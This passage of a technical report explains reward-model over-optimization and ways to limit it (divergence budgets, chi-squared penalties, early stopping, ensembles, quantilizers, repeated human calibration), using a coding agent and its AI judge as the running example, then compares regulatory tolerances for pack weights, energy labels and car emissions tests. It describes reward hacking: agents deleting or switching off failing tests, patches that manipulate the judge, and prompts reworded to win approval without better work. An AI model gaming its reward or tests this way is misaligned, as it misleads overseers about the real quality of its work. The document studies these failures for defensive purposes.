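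Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. This suggests that over-optimization can be regular enough to forecast once someone has measured α and β. But the researchers needed the gold score throughout to measure them, and a company with 200 human labels does not have it.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed the decline and raised gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold score, so a divergence budget measured for one method would be wrong for the other. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how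 much gain a given number of comparisons can support.

The measured curves also rule out the simplest explanation, independent normal errors. With such errors, the expected true value is a fixed fraction of the score, like the 0.64 in the first example, so it cannot fall while the score rises. Gao and colleagues point out that a curve that turns down means either that the errors have a different distribution or that something besides random noise is involved. The gold model's disagreements with people would be an additional source of error.

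### The place of the errors matters more than their number

Developers commonly judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. This measure treats all mistakes as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified form of reinforcement learning and found that some mistakes make no difference and others help.

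An error usually does no harm if the mistaken reward is below the policy's current average, because training moves the policy away from such outputs. The coding judge's 15 wrongly rejected patches are probably errors of this kind, since the agent can still learn from the 113 good patches that the judge accepted. The 27 wrongly accepted patches are more dangerous because they earn the full reward.

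Scoring errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces also have little effect, since training seldom reinforces those outputs. But Shang and colleagues prove this only for a limited training time, and the output's starting probability must be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. Best-of-*n* sampling with a large *n* searches for such rare outputs, so an error that is harmless in a short training run can determine which output is selected.

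The helpful errors wrongly mark mediocre outputs as bad. If a policy produces a mediocre answer much more often than an excellent one, training on the correct reward can make it settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. The error steers the policy away from that answer and towards the excellent one. Shang and colleagues also designed versions of ranking accuracy that give harmful errors more weight. These typically predicted training results better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

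*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example in which every quantity can be calculated. A policy has five possible outputs, and two judges score them.

| Output | Probability | True reward | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
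| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, the average true reward is 0.31. Judge A seems excellent on the reference policy, with a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward and an average absolute error of 0.05. Choosing the best of eight outputs by its scores raises the average true reward to 0.68. Choosing the best of 100 gives only 0.29, lower than with no selection, and the average approaches 0.10 as output e is chosen more often. Judge B overrates the most common output, so choosing the better of just two outputs by its scores lowers the average true reward to 0.18.

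The maintainers would find judge B's fault in any calibration, since it affects half of outputs. Judge A's worst mistake affects 1 output in 200, so a sample of 200 would miss it 37% of the time, and a single case might look like an oddity. A small amount of selection would seem to confirm that judge A was sound.

Distance from the reference policy does not by itself determine the size of the error either. Wahi constructs an example in which a policy far from the reference has a smaller error than one close to it, because the distant policy has moved away from the judge's mistake. The chi-squared bound limits the harm possible at a given distance, but whether that harm occurs depends on the direction in which the policy has moved.

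Wahi also reports that in a production system, a program revised the prompt of a language model that looked for defects. One revision raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the model's precision in identifying defects had not changed.

Training sometimes improves performance on the true objective while making a serious fault more common. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots that succeeded more often after training on a visual reward model, even as one kind of failure became more common. The reward model was weak on the cases that training made more frequent, and its standard evaluation did not reveal this. A company that tracked only its agent's overall merge rate could miss a similar fault.

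## Limiting optimization to what the calibration supports

The coding company calibrated its judge only on patches that the reference policy writes, and training leads the agent to write patches outside that range. The designer can limit this in several ways, each of which requires setting a number.

| Method | Number the designer supplies | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence budget | Largest divergence allowed | Distance from the reference policy |
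| Penalty set by proxy quality | Correlation between proxy and true reward | Distance, weighed against proxy gain |
| Early stopping | Largest angle between proxy and true reward | Length of training |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Weight on disagreement between reward models | Reward for disputed outputs |
| Quantilizer | Share *q* of outputs to choose from | How much more likely any output can become |

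### A divergence budget from the amount of data

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias connect the divergence budget *K* to *M*, the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a sensible answer to a given prompt with probability *p*.

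A data set of *M* comparisons contains at most 2*M* different responses, so on average at most 2*pM* of them suit a new prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward is just the average. The most a policy can gain is therefore roughly what it would get by picking the best of 2*pM* normal draws. A policy within *K* nats of the reference policy (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) also can't gain more than σ√(2*K*). Together, these limits give

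gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

The gain grows as the square root of either the budget *K* or ln(*pM*), which is roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. If *K* is much smaller than ln(*pM*), the developer doesn't use all the value in the data. If *K* is much larger, the optimizer has more room to exploit errors but can gain hardly any more true reward. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a *K* near ln(*pM*).

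For *M* = 300,000 and *p* = 0.001, *pM* is 300 and *K* is 5.7 nats. The gain is at most 3.4σ, and raising the budget to 20 nats could add at most 0.2σ. 5.7 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 810 responses, according to the formula Aminian and colleagues use for best-of-*N* sampling, KL ≤ ln *N* − 1 + 1/*N*.

The value of *p* is hard to determine. Aouad and colleagues describe *p* as a stylized measure of how well comparisons made for one prompt apply to another. Nobody can count the pool of possible responses, and a real reward model generalizes through features that responses share, not because the same response suits two prompts. If *p* were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the budget would be 8.0 nats, or the best of about 8,150 responses, and if it were 0.0001, the budget would be 3.4 nats, or the best of about 80.

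The formula also gives only an upper limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that a developer can achieve a gain of the same order if *p*√(2*M*) is at least 4, but that value is 0.77 in this example. Meeting the condition with *p* = 0.001 would take 8 million comparisons. Their proof also relies on a special data set containing comparisons of every pair within a small group of responses.

In their experiments, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each proxy, they found the *N* at which best-of-*N* sampling gave the highest true reward. For the smallest proxy, that peak followed √(ln *M*) closely (*R*² = 0.992), but plain ln *M* fitted almost as well (0.990). The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. These results are good evidence for how slowly the gain grows with data, but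 weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the experiments used the true reward to find each peak and did not include policy training.

The coding company can't apply the rule directly because its judge is a general language model with a prompt, not a model trained on a known number of comparisons of patches.

### Penalties set by the quality of the proxy

The company does know how well its judge agrees with the panel. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of information to set a penalty. Their agent maximizes

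average proxy reward − λ√χ²,  with λ = σ√(1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy and σ is the proxy's standard deviation there. A correlation of 0.9 gives a λ of 0.44σ, and a correlation of 0.53 gives 0.85σ. They prove that if the gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty, the true reward has risen too.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence because it penalizes rare behaviour more strongly than the KL divergence. They also compare the occupancy of two policies, which is how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. Developers of chat models usually compare only the actions. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but after many steps the patients' blood sugar is far outside the healthy range.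 The two comparisons are equivalent for a chat model that answers a single prompt, but they can differ for a coding agent that runs commands and reads the results before it writes a patch.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy measures the cost of insulin instead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The other two environments are the traffic simulator and a chat model. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and diabetes.

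| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

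Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its reference policy. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy prevented this in every case, but it could not make up for what the proxy left out. Training with it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the diabetes simulator, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. For the chat model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage over the usual KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

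These results are also somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the best true reward. A developer who has only a proxy can't choose the strength this way.

Liu and colleagues avoid that step. Their agent trains against the least favourable true reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy, so it maximizes the guaranteed gain itself. They tried several values of *r* in each environment and kept the value that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. In the same five environments, their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the actual true reward. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did better when that assumption held and lost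 its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training.

Both methods estimate the divergence by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the agents from Laidlaw and colleagues still sometimes entered situations the reference policy never reached, because the second network had too little training, and that more training reduced the problem. In such situations the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be, so Liu and colleagues left those runs out of the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately.

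The coding company's 200 verdicts give *r* = 0.53 ± 0.13 (*k* = 2). If training raises the judge's acceptance rate from 70% to 85%, and the panel still merges 81% of accepted patches and 25% of rejected ones, the merge rate rises from 64% to 72%. But the correlation alone guarantees a merge rate of at least 64% only if the chi-squared divergence is at most 0.15. Choosing the better of two patches by a numerical score produces a divergence of 0.33. The worst-case guarantee therefore supports almost no training with this judge, and the company will need new measurements to go further.

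### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues leave the proxy reward unchanged and calculate when to stop optimizing it. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function is then a direction, and a policy gets more reward the further it lies in that direction. The proxy and true rewards are two directions separated by an angle θ.

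At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. But no frequency can fall below zero, so the policy soon reaches the boundary of what is possible and has to move along it, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's, and the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction is then at most φ + θ from the movement, so the true reward must still be rising as long as φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently cos φ > sin θ. The developer can measure cos φ by dividing the proxy gain per unit of movement by the largest gain per unit that any direction would give. The rule is to stop training when this ratio falls below sin θ. If the developer believes the proxy and the true reward are at most 30° apart, training stops when the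 ratio falls below 0.5. For 60°, it stops below 0.87.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. In the four fifths of cases where the true reward would not have fallen, stopping could only lose reward. The rule makes sense where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

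Setting θ too large only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but setting it too small can be as bad as having no rule at all. The correlation from the company's 200 verdicts does not provide this angle, because the angle gives equal weight to situations that the reference policy never reaches. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgments of the true reward. The frequencies would also be hard to use, since the company would need a coordinate for every patch the agent could write.

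### Ensembles and the errors they share

A developer can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and give less reward where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which sets some starting values and the order of the data. They compared the average score with two cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtract the standard deviation from the average, which gives a simple lower confidence bound.

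Three invented patches show how the rules work:

| Patch | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus standard deviation | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 from all five | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

Of patches A and B, the average ranks the bad one higher, while both cautious rules correctly put the good one first. But every rule ranks patch C above both, because all five models make the same mistake about it.

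Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of people and reversed a quarter of the comparisons, because human labellers disagree about a quarter of the time. With best-of-*n* sampling up to *n* = 12,500, the cautious rules showed no over-optimization, and the final true score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final score.

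To find where the disagreement comes from, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models, each with a different seed, and turned each into five reward models. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. When one reward model picked the best of several outputs, models from the same pretraining also overrated its choice, while models from other pretrainings scored it much lower. Ensembles that combined different pretrainings therefore worked better than ensembles like Coste and colleagues', whose members all share one pretraining. They still failed when every member had the same weakness. For example, summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats.

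Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. Suppose five judges each give a patch 0.95. It may be worth 0.95, with no error, or 0.1, with an error of 0.85 from every judge. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is the disagreement between them. If each of *J* judges has an error variance of σ² and their errors have an average correlation ρ, then

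expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(*J* − 1)/*J*

With five judges and ρ = 0.8, the expected disagreement is only 0.16σ². By the general formula for correlated errors, their average has an error variance of 0.84σ², about the same as the average of 1.2 independent judges. A developer who treated the disagreement as the uncertainty would greatly underestimate the error.

The developer therefore needs a reference outside the ensemble, such as human verdicts. Afrin and Shihab warn that errors in this reference look exactly like errors that all the judges share. They suggest using two references whose errors are independent, for example an exact check and a separate judge. The coding company could use the panel's verdicts and the bug reports that arrive in the months after a merge.

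Other recent work extends pessimism without removing this limit. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers the worst reward within a confidence set around the fitted one. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst case over an ensemble to a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that calculated uncertainty sets cover the limited number of comparisons but not what the model failed to learn in pretraining. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the ensemble shares a bias, enlarging it still leads to one policy, but that policy is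 the best one for the biased average reward.

### Accepting a range of scores

Engineers making a 20.00 mm shaft accept any diameter within the tolerance instead of getting as close to 20.00 mm as possible, and a designer could treat a reward the same way. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. For example, a satisficing coding agent would submit any patch that scored at least 0.8.

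The tolerance does not determine which of those patches the agent submits. One agent might draw patches from the reference policy until one reaches 0.8. Another might search for the quickest way to reach 0.8 and find that switching off the failing test always works. Both meet the tolerance, and so does an agent that maximizes the score.

A designer can also cap the reward, so that every score above 0.8 earns the same amount. The agent then gains nothing by scoring higher, but it can still take extreme measures to make reaching the cap more likely. If an honest repair passes 95% of the time and a patch that manipulates the judge passes 99.9% of the time, the capped reward favours manipulation. The coding judge's verdicts already cap the reward in this way, since every accepted patch earns 1, however good or bad it is.

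Aspiration-based agents aim for a target, such as an average score of 0.8, instead of a maximum. They also need a rule for choosing how to reach it. An agent can average 0.8 by writing patches that all score about 0.8, or by manipulating the score to get 1.0 in four cases out of five and failing with a zero in the rest.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, adds the missing rule. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score and picks one at random from the top share *q*. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of output *a* under the reference policy. An output in the top share now has the probability *P*(*a*)/*q*, and every other output has zero, so no output becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *h*(*a*) is the harm from output *a*, which can't be negative, and *Q* is the quantilizer's distribution, then

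Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*P*(*a*)/*q*)*h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *P*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the reference policy. If 1 in 1,000 reference patches opens a security hole, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will choose such a patch at most 1 time in 100, even if the judge gives those patches its highest score. The designer does not have to know which outputs are harmful or how the judge goes wrong. The agent that draws patches until one scores at least 0.8 is also a quantilizer, with *q* equal to the share of reference patches that score that high.

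Best-of-*n* sampling has the same limit with *n* in place of 1/*q*, because a harmful patch must be among the *n* candidates before the agent can choose it. For the same limit on harm, the quantilizer scores higher. With normally distributed scores, a random choice from the top 10% averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.54. Aminian and colleagues analyse a related compromise, soft best-of-*N*, which chooses randomly among *N* candidates but is more likely to choose those with higher scores. They found that it reduced over-optimization, especially with a poor proxy.

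To choose *q*, the company needs to know how often the reference policy causes harm. If the panel found no security holes in 200 patches, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, with 95% confidence. A company that tolerates a rate of 1% could not justify any selection on that evidence. To use *q* = 0.1, it would need to show a rate below 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 patches without a security hole.

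The company also has to apply the rule to whole patches. If the agent took ten steps to write a patch and chose each step from the better half of its options, the limit on harm would be 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the original level. Because a quantilizer only chooses among actions the reference policy already takes, it can't fix bugs that the reference policy never fixes.

### Measuring again

All these limits depend on a calibration that becomes less relevant as the agent changes. The company can renew the calibration by asking the maintainers to read the new agent's patches.

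Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated calibration on small language models, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrained the proxy and optimized the policy again. The proxy came closer to the true reward with each round, but most of the improvement came by the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. The most reliable approach was to train each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restart the policy from the original reference. Policies that continued from an over-optimized predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better proxy.

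Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse old comparisons instead of collecting new ones. They give more weight to comparisons between answers that the policy has become more likely to write, and they measure the KL penalty from the latest policy. In a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter language model, this raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written reference from 63% to 74%, according to the larger reward model.

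The reweighting may explain only a small part of the gain. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised the probability ratios to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of 1,000 into a weight of 1.007. In a separate comparison with one run per method, moving the starting point of the KL penalty raised the share from 60% to 68% without changing the reward model. The full method reached 72%.

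Reweighting also can't add information about new behaviour. A common approximation treats *n* reweighted labels as equivalent to *n*/(1 + χ²) fresh ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. At a divergence of 9, the company's 200 verdicts would be equivalent to only 20 fresh ones.

The coding company therefore collects new verdicts and adopts this procedure:

1. *Record the calibration.* The judge accepts 70% of the reference policy's patches. The panel would merge 81% of the accepted patches and 25% of the rejected ones, or 64% overall.
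2. *Set a budget for one round.* The company chooses a KL divergence of 2 nats. A policy that kept only 14% of the reference policy's patches would have moved this far, and any such 14% includes about 27 of the 200 labelled patches. At 5.7 nats it would include fewer than one.
3. *Train on the judge's verdicts.* Training stops at 2 nats, or earlier if the agent begins to delete tests or break another condition of validity.
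4. *Read new patches.* The same panel reads 200 of the new agent's patches for fresh tasks, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The company mixes in some patches the panel has read before, to check that its standards have not changed.
5. *Compare the merge rate with the prediction from the last calibration.* If they agree within their combined expanded uncertainty and the merge rate has risen, the new verdicts become the calibration. The next 2 nats then start from the new agent.
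6. *Otherwise, go back.* The company returns to the last agent that passed and improves the judge using all the verdicts so far. Any further training starts again from the original reference policy.

The 2 nats are a judgement about how often to measure. They are far more than the worst-case guarantee supports, so the company relies on the panel's readings to detect a decline. Two rounds might go like this:

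| Agent | Judge accepts | Predicted merge rate | Measured merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | – | 64% |
| After round 1 | 84% | 72% | 71% |
| After round 2 | 93% | 76% | 66% |

After round 1 the prediction holds, and the company continues. The panel would now merge 80% of the patches the judge accepts and still merge 25% of those it rejects, which gives the prediction for round 2. The merge rate measured in round 2 is ten points below that prediction, which exceeds the expanded uncertainty of nine points for the difference. The company stops and returns to the agent from round 1. It would have inferred steady progress from the judge's acceptance rate alone. The drop in the merge rate from 71% to 66% would not have been conclusive by itself, because sampling alone could produce a drop that large.

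The agent from round 1 has a merge rate of 0.71, with a standard uncertainty of 0.044 that includes the effect of which maintainers were chosen. The company's 5% rule requires a merge rate of at least 0.67, so the agent passes. Because the company chose this agent partly for its high result, the panel should read one more set of patches before release.

Three maintainers each spend 30 minutes reading each patch, so a set of 200 takes 300 hours. The seven points gained in round 1 save an average of 3.5 minutes per patch, which makes up for the reading time after about 5,100 patches. If a later round added only one point, it would take 36,000 patches, and the company might reasonably stop even though the judge and the panel still agreed.

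## How manufacturers have used the tolerances in official tests

The coding company has its maintainers read new patches after each round of training, in case the agent has learned to exploit the judge. Regulators have a similar problem with manufacturers who design products to do well in official tests. Many of these tests have published tolerances, some decades old, so their history shows what happens when the party under test optimizes against a tolerance.

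### Why packs must be full on average

A machine that fills 500 g packs of flour never puts in exactly 500 g, so no packer could obey a law against every light pack. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 76/211/EEC* (1976) instead sets three rules for packs that carry a small "e" on the label:

- On average, the packs must contain at least the declared quantity.
- Only a few packs may fall short by more than a "tolerable negative error", which is 15 g for a 500 g pack.
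- No pack may fall short by more than twice that error, or 30 g.

The average rule matters most. Suppose the law limited only the weight of single packs and allowed up to 2.5% of them to weigh less than 485 g. (The Directive's sampling plan for batches of 501 to 3,200 packs would pass a batch with 2.5% of its packs below that limit about 98% of the time.) If the weights were normally distributed, the packer could lower the average to 485 g plus 1.96 standard deviations.

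| Standard deviation of the filling machine | Lowest average with the single-pack limit alone | Lowest average with the average rule added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 g | 488.9 g | 500 g |
| 5 g | 494.8 g | 500 g |
| 10 g | 504.6 g | 504.6 g |

If the single-pack limit were the only rule, the owner of the 5 g machine could leave out 5.2 g of flour per pack, or 52 tonnes over ten million packs. A more precise machine would let the owner leave out 11.1 g per pack. The average rule removes this gain. The single-pack limit still matters for the 10 g machine, whose owner has to overfill by 4.6 g per pack or buy a more precise one.

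Inspectors can't know the true average of a batch, so they weigh a sample of *n* packs and accept the batch if

sample average ≥ 500 g − *t* × *s*/√*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the sample and *t* comes from a statistical table. For 50 packs *t* is 2.68, so with *s* = 5 g the limit is 498.1 g. This is guarded rejection, which gives the packer the benefit of the sampling error. A packer who aimed for 494.8 g would almost never pass, but one who aimed for 499 g would pass about 90% of the time. The average rule therefore has a small exploitable margin of its own. The packer also has to keep records of its production checks for the authorities, and a steady average of 499 g would show up there.

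Before the Directive, some member countries required every pack to contain at least the stated amount, while others required this only on average. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive* (1973) chose the average requirement, partly because people buy such goods several times a year, so light and heavy packs balance out. Consumer groups wanted tighter limits for single packs. The Commission refused because packers would have had to buy costlier machines, slow production or systematically overfill packs. It stressed that the permitted error was a "limitation of scatter" and not a routine allowance for short filling.

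American inspectors use a similar procedure, described in NIST's *Handbook 133* (2026). The average of a lot must reach the labelled quantity, and each pack has a Maximum Allowable Variation, which is 21.7 g for a 500 g pack. In a lot of 251 to 3,200 packs, the inspector tests 24, and none may fall short by more than that. If this were the only requirement, the owner of the 5 g machine could aim for 492.6 g and still pass 95% of the time, so inspectors apply both. Heavy packs can make up for slightly light ones, but not for a pack that is 25 g short. The handbook sets hardly any limits on overfilling, which packers avoid anyway because they pay for the extra flour.

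### Energy labels and the inspectors' margin

European Union (EU) law sets minimum efficiency requirements, known as ecodesign rules, for many household products and grades products on an energy label. Manufacturers test their own products and declare the results. National authorities later retest some products. Two laboratories rarely get exactly the same result, so the authorities accept a difference, often 10%, which the law calls a verification tolerance.

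Some manufacturers have deliberately used the tolerances in official tests, much as a driver could use the police margin in JCGM's speed-limit example. A driver who knows that the police act only at 107 km/h can choose to exceed the limit by driving at 105 km/h.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2016) describes three ways manufacturers have used the tolerances. Suppose a refrigerator must use no more than 200 kWh a year to earn a certain class, and its manufacturer measures 214 kWh. The manufacturer could declare 200 kWh in the technical file, declare 214 kWh but claim the better class because 214 is within 10% of 200, or declare 214 kWh in the file and print a lower figure on the label. An authority that compares its own measurement with a declared 200 kWh will accept anything up to 220 kWh, so it is unlikely to object in the first case.

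Misuse of the tolerances was the "general rule" in the lighting industry, and even the technical standards described it. When a revision of the lamp label clarified what the tolerances were for, manufacturers and importers had to move most of their halogen lamps from class C to class D. The Commission found only anecdotal evidence of misuse in other industries. It could not measure the lost energy savings, so it calculated what a 5% loss in one product group would mean.

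The repair left the size of the tolerances unchanged and restricted who may use them. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/2282* (2016) amended 25 ecodesign regulations so that only the authorities may apply the tolerances. An authority now works in this order:

1. It checks the documents. The declared values must be no better than the manufacturer's own test results and must meet the legal requirements without any tolerance. The published values must be no better than the declared ones. If any of these checks fails, the model fails without a laboratory test.
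2. It tests one unit. The result must agree with the declared value within the tolerance.
3. If that unit fails, it tests three more, and their average must be within the tolerance.

A companion law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/254* (2017), did the same for 15 sets of label rules. For one measure of a dishwasher's energy consumption, it allows a tolerance of 10% for a single unit and 6% for the average of three. The 6% is close to the 5.8% obtained by dividing 10% by √3, the factor by which averaging three units reduces the variation if it is random. For most other quantities, the law allows the same tolerance for the average as for a single unit.

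The new procedure makes it illegal to count the tolerance as part of the product's performance, but the document check relies on manufacturers reporting their test results honestly. If the refrigerator's manufacturer writes 200 kWh in the test report as well, the authority's reading of 214 kWh is still within the 10% tolerance.

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2016) supported reserving the tolerances for the authorities but warned that products within the legal limit could now fail. Suppose the limit for a device on standby is 0.50 W, a manufacturer declares 0.30 W, and the authority measures 0.45 W. The device meets the limit but fails, because at this level the measurement may exceed the declared value by only 0.10 W. This is reasonable, since the published figure was wrong. The manufacturer could have avoided it by declaring 0.45 W.

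A lighting federation, quoted by the consumer organisation BEUC (2012), argued that some products would miss the legal thresholds without the tolerances, because regulators had based those thresholds on the values available at the time. If an entire industry uses a tolerance to declare values 10% too good and a regulator bases the limit on them, removing the tolerance later makes the requirement 10% stricter. The Commission concluded that removing the tolerances would ban lamps that legislators had meant to keep on sale. It therefore left the three ecodesign regulations for lighting out of the 2016 reform, so that it could change the tolerances and the thresholds together later.

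### Fuel consumption under the old European test

Until 2017, the EU measured the fuel consumption and CO₂ emissions of new cars with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A manufacturer first took a car to a test track, let it roll from high speed and recorded how quickly it slowed down. This gave the road load, the resistance from air and tyres. A laboratory then set its rollers to that resistance and measured emissions while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds.

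Each step left manufacturers some latitude. According to the Dutch research organisation TNO, they could use tyres with low rolling resistance, favourable wheel alignment, a warm engine compartment and a battery charged before the test, so that the engine had to generate less electricity. *Supporting analysis on real-world light-duty vehicle CO2 emissions* (Ligterink, Smokers et al., 2016) adds sloping test tracks to the list and notes that tracks advertised their low rolling resistance. Manufacturers could also declare a CO₂ value slightly below the measured one, as long as the difference stayed within a tolerance.

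TNO's independent tests are the best evidence that manufacturers came to use this latitude. Between 1996 and 2004, TNO's results fell on both sides of the official values. They averaged 181 g/km and varied by 12.7 g/km in either direction. In later tests with the official weight and road load, the official value lay at the bottom of TNO's range, on average 13 g/km below TNO's result. Repeated tests at TNO differed by only about 3 g/km, so random error in its laboratory cannot explain the shift. A separate set of tests by TNO (2016) found a difference of about 20 g/km.

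If the earlier variation of 12.7 g/km was a standard deviation, a manufacturer could gain 13 g/km just by running four tests under randomly varying conditions and keeping the lowest result. The same arithmetic applies to choosing the best of four patches.

The difference on the road was larger. For the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) study *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) collected fuel data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. Real CO₂ emissions exceeded the official figures by about 8% for new cars in 2001 and 39% in 2017. Over those years the official average fell from 170 to 119 g/km, or 30%, while the estimated real average fell only from 182 to 163 g/km, or 10%. About two thirds of the official improvement therefore did not occur in real driving.

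Some of the data came from drivers who chose to report their fuel use and may not be typical. That could affect the size of the gap, but it would not explain why the gap grew in all 15 sources. A German survey designed to represent the population also agreed closely with the largest set of drivers' reports.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap came from tolerances. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that road load accounted for more than a third of it, and another that latitude in laboratory testing accounted for more than half. Ligterink and colleagues instead found four causes of similar size:

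- different weather, driving and vehicle weight on the road
- equipment that the test left out, such as air conditioning
- test results optimized within the permitted range
- technology that worked better in the test than on the road

They attribute the growth since 2007 to the last two causes. Stop-start systems, which switch off the engine when the car stands still, are an example of the fourth. Cars stood still for 20.7% of the NEDC but for only 9.8% of a test cycle based on real driving, so the systems saved a larger share of fuel in the test. A manufacturer could gain from this without using any tolerance. In earlier years, the NEDC had matched real fuel consumption fairly well for cars that had not been designed around the test, but Ligterink and colleagues consider that match accidental.

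The timing fits this account. Official emissions fell by about 3% a year after the EU introduced mandatory CO₂ targets in 2009, compared with 1% a year before. The gap also tended to jump when manufacturers launched new versions of a model. ICCT (2017) found that the gap grew faster in the EU than in the United States or Japan between 2001 and 2014. Cars and driving also differ between these markets, so the comparison supports the explanation but can't prove it.

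After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Tietge and colleagues suggest several reasons, including less pressure once manufacturers had met the 2015 target, fewer diesel sales and closer public attention. Manufacturers may also have used up most of the latitude the tests allowed.

### What the new car test changed

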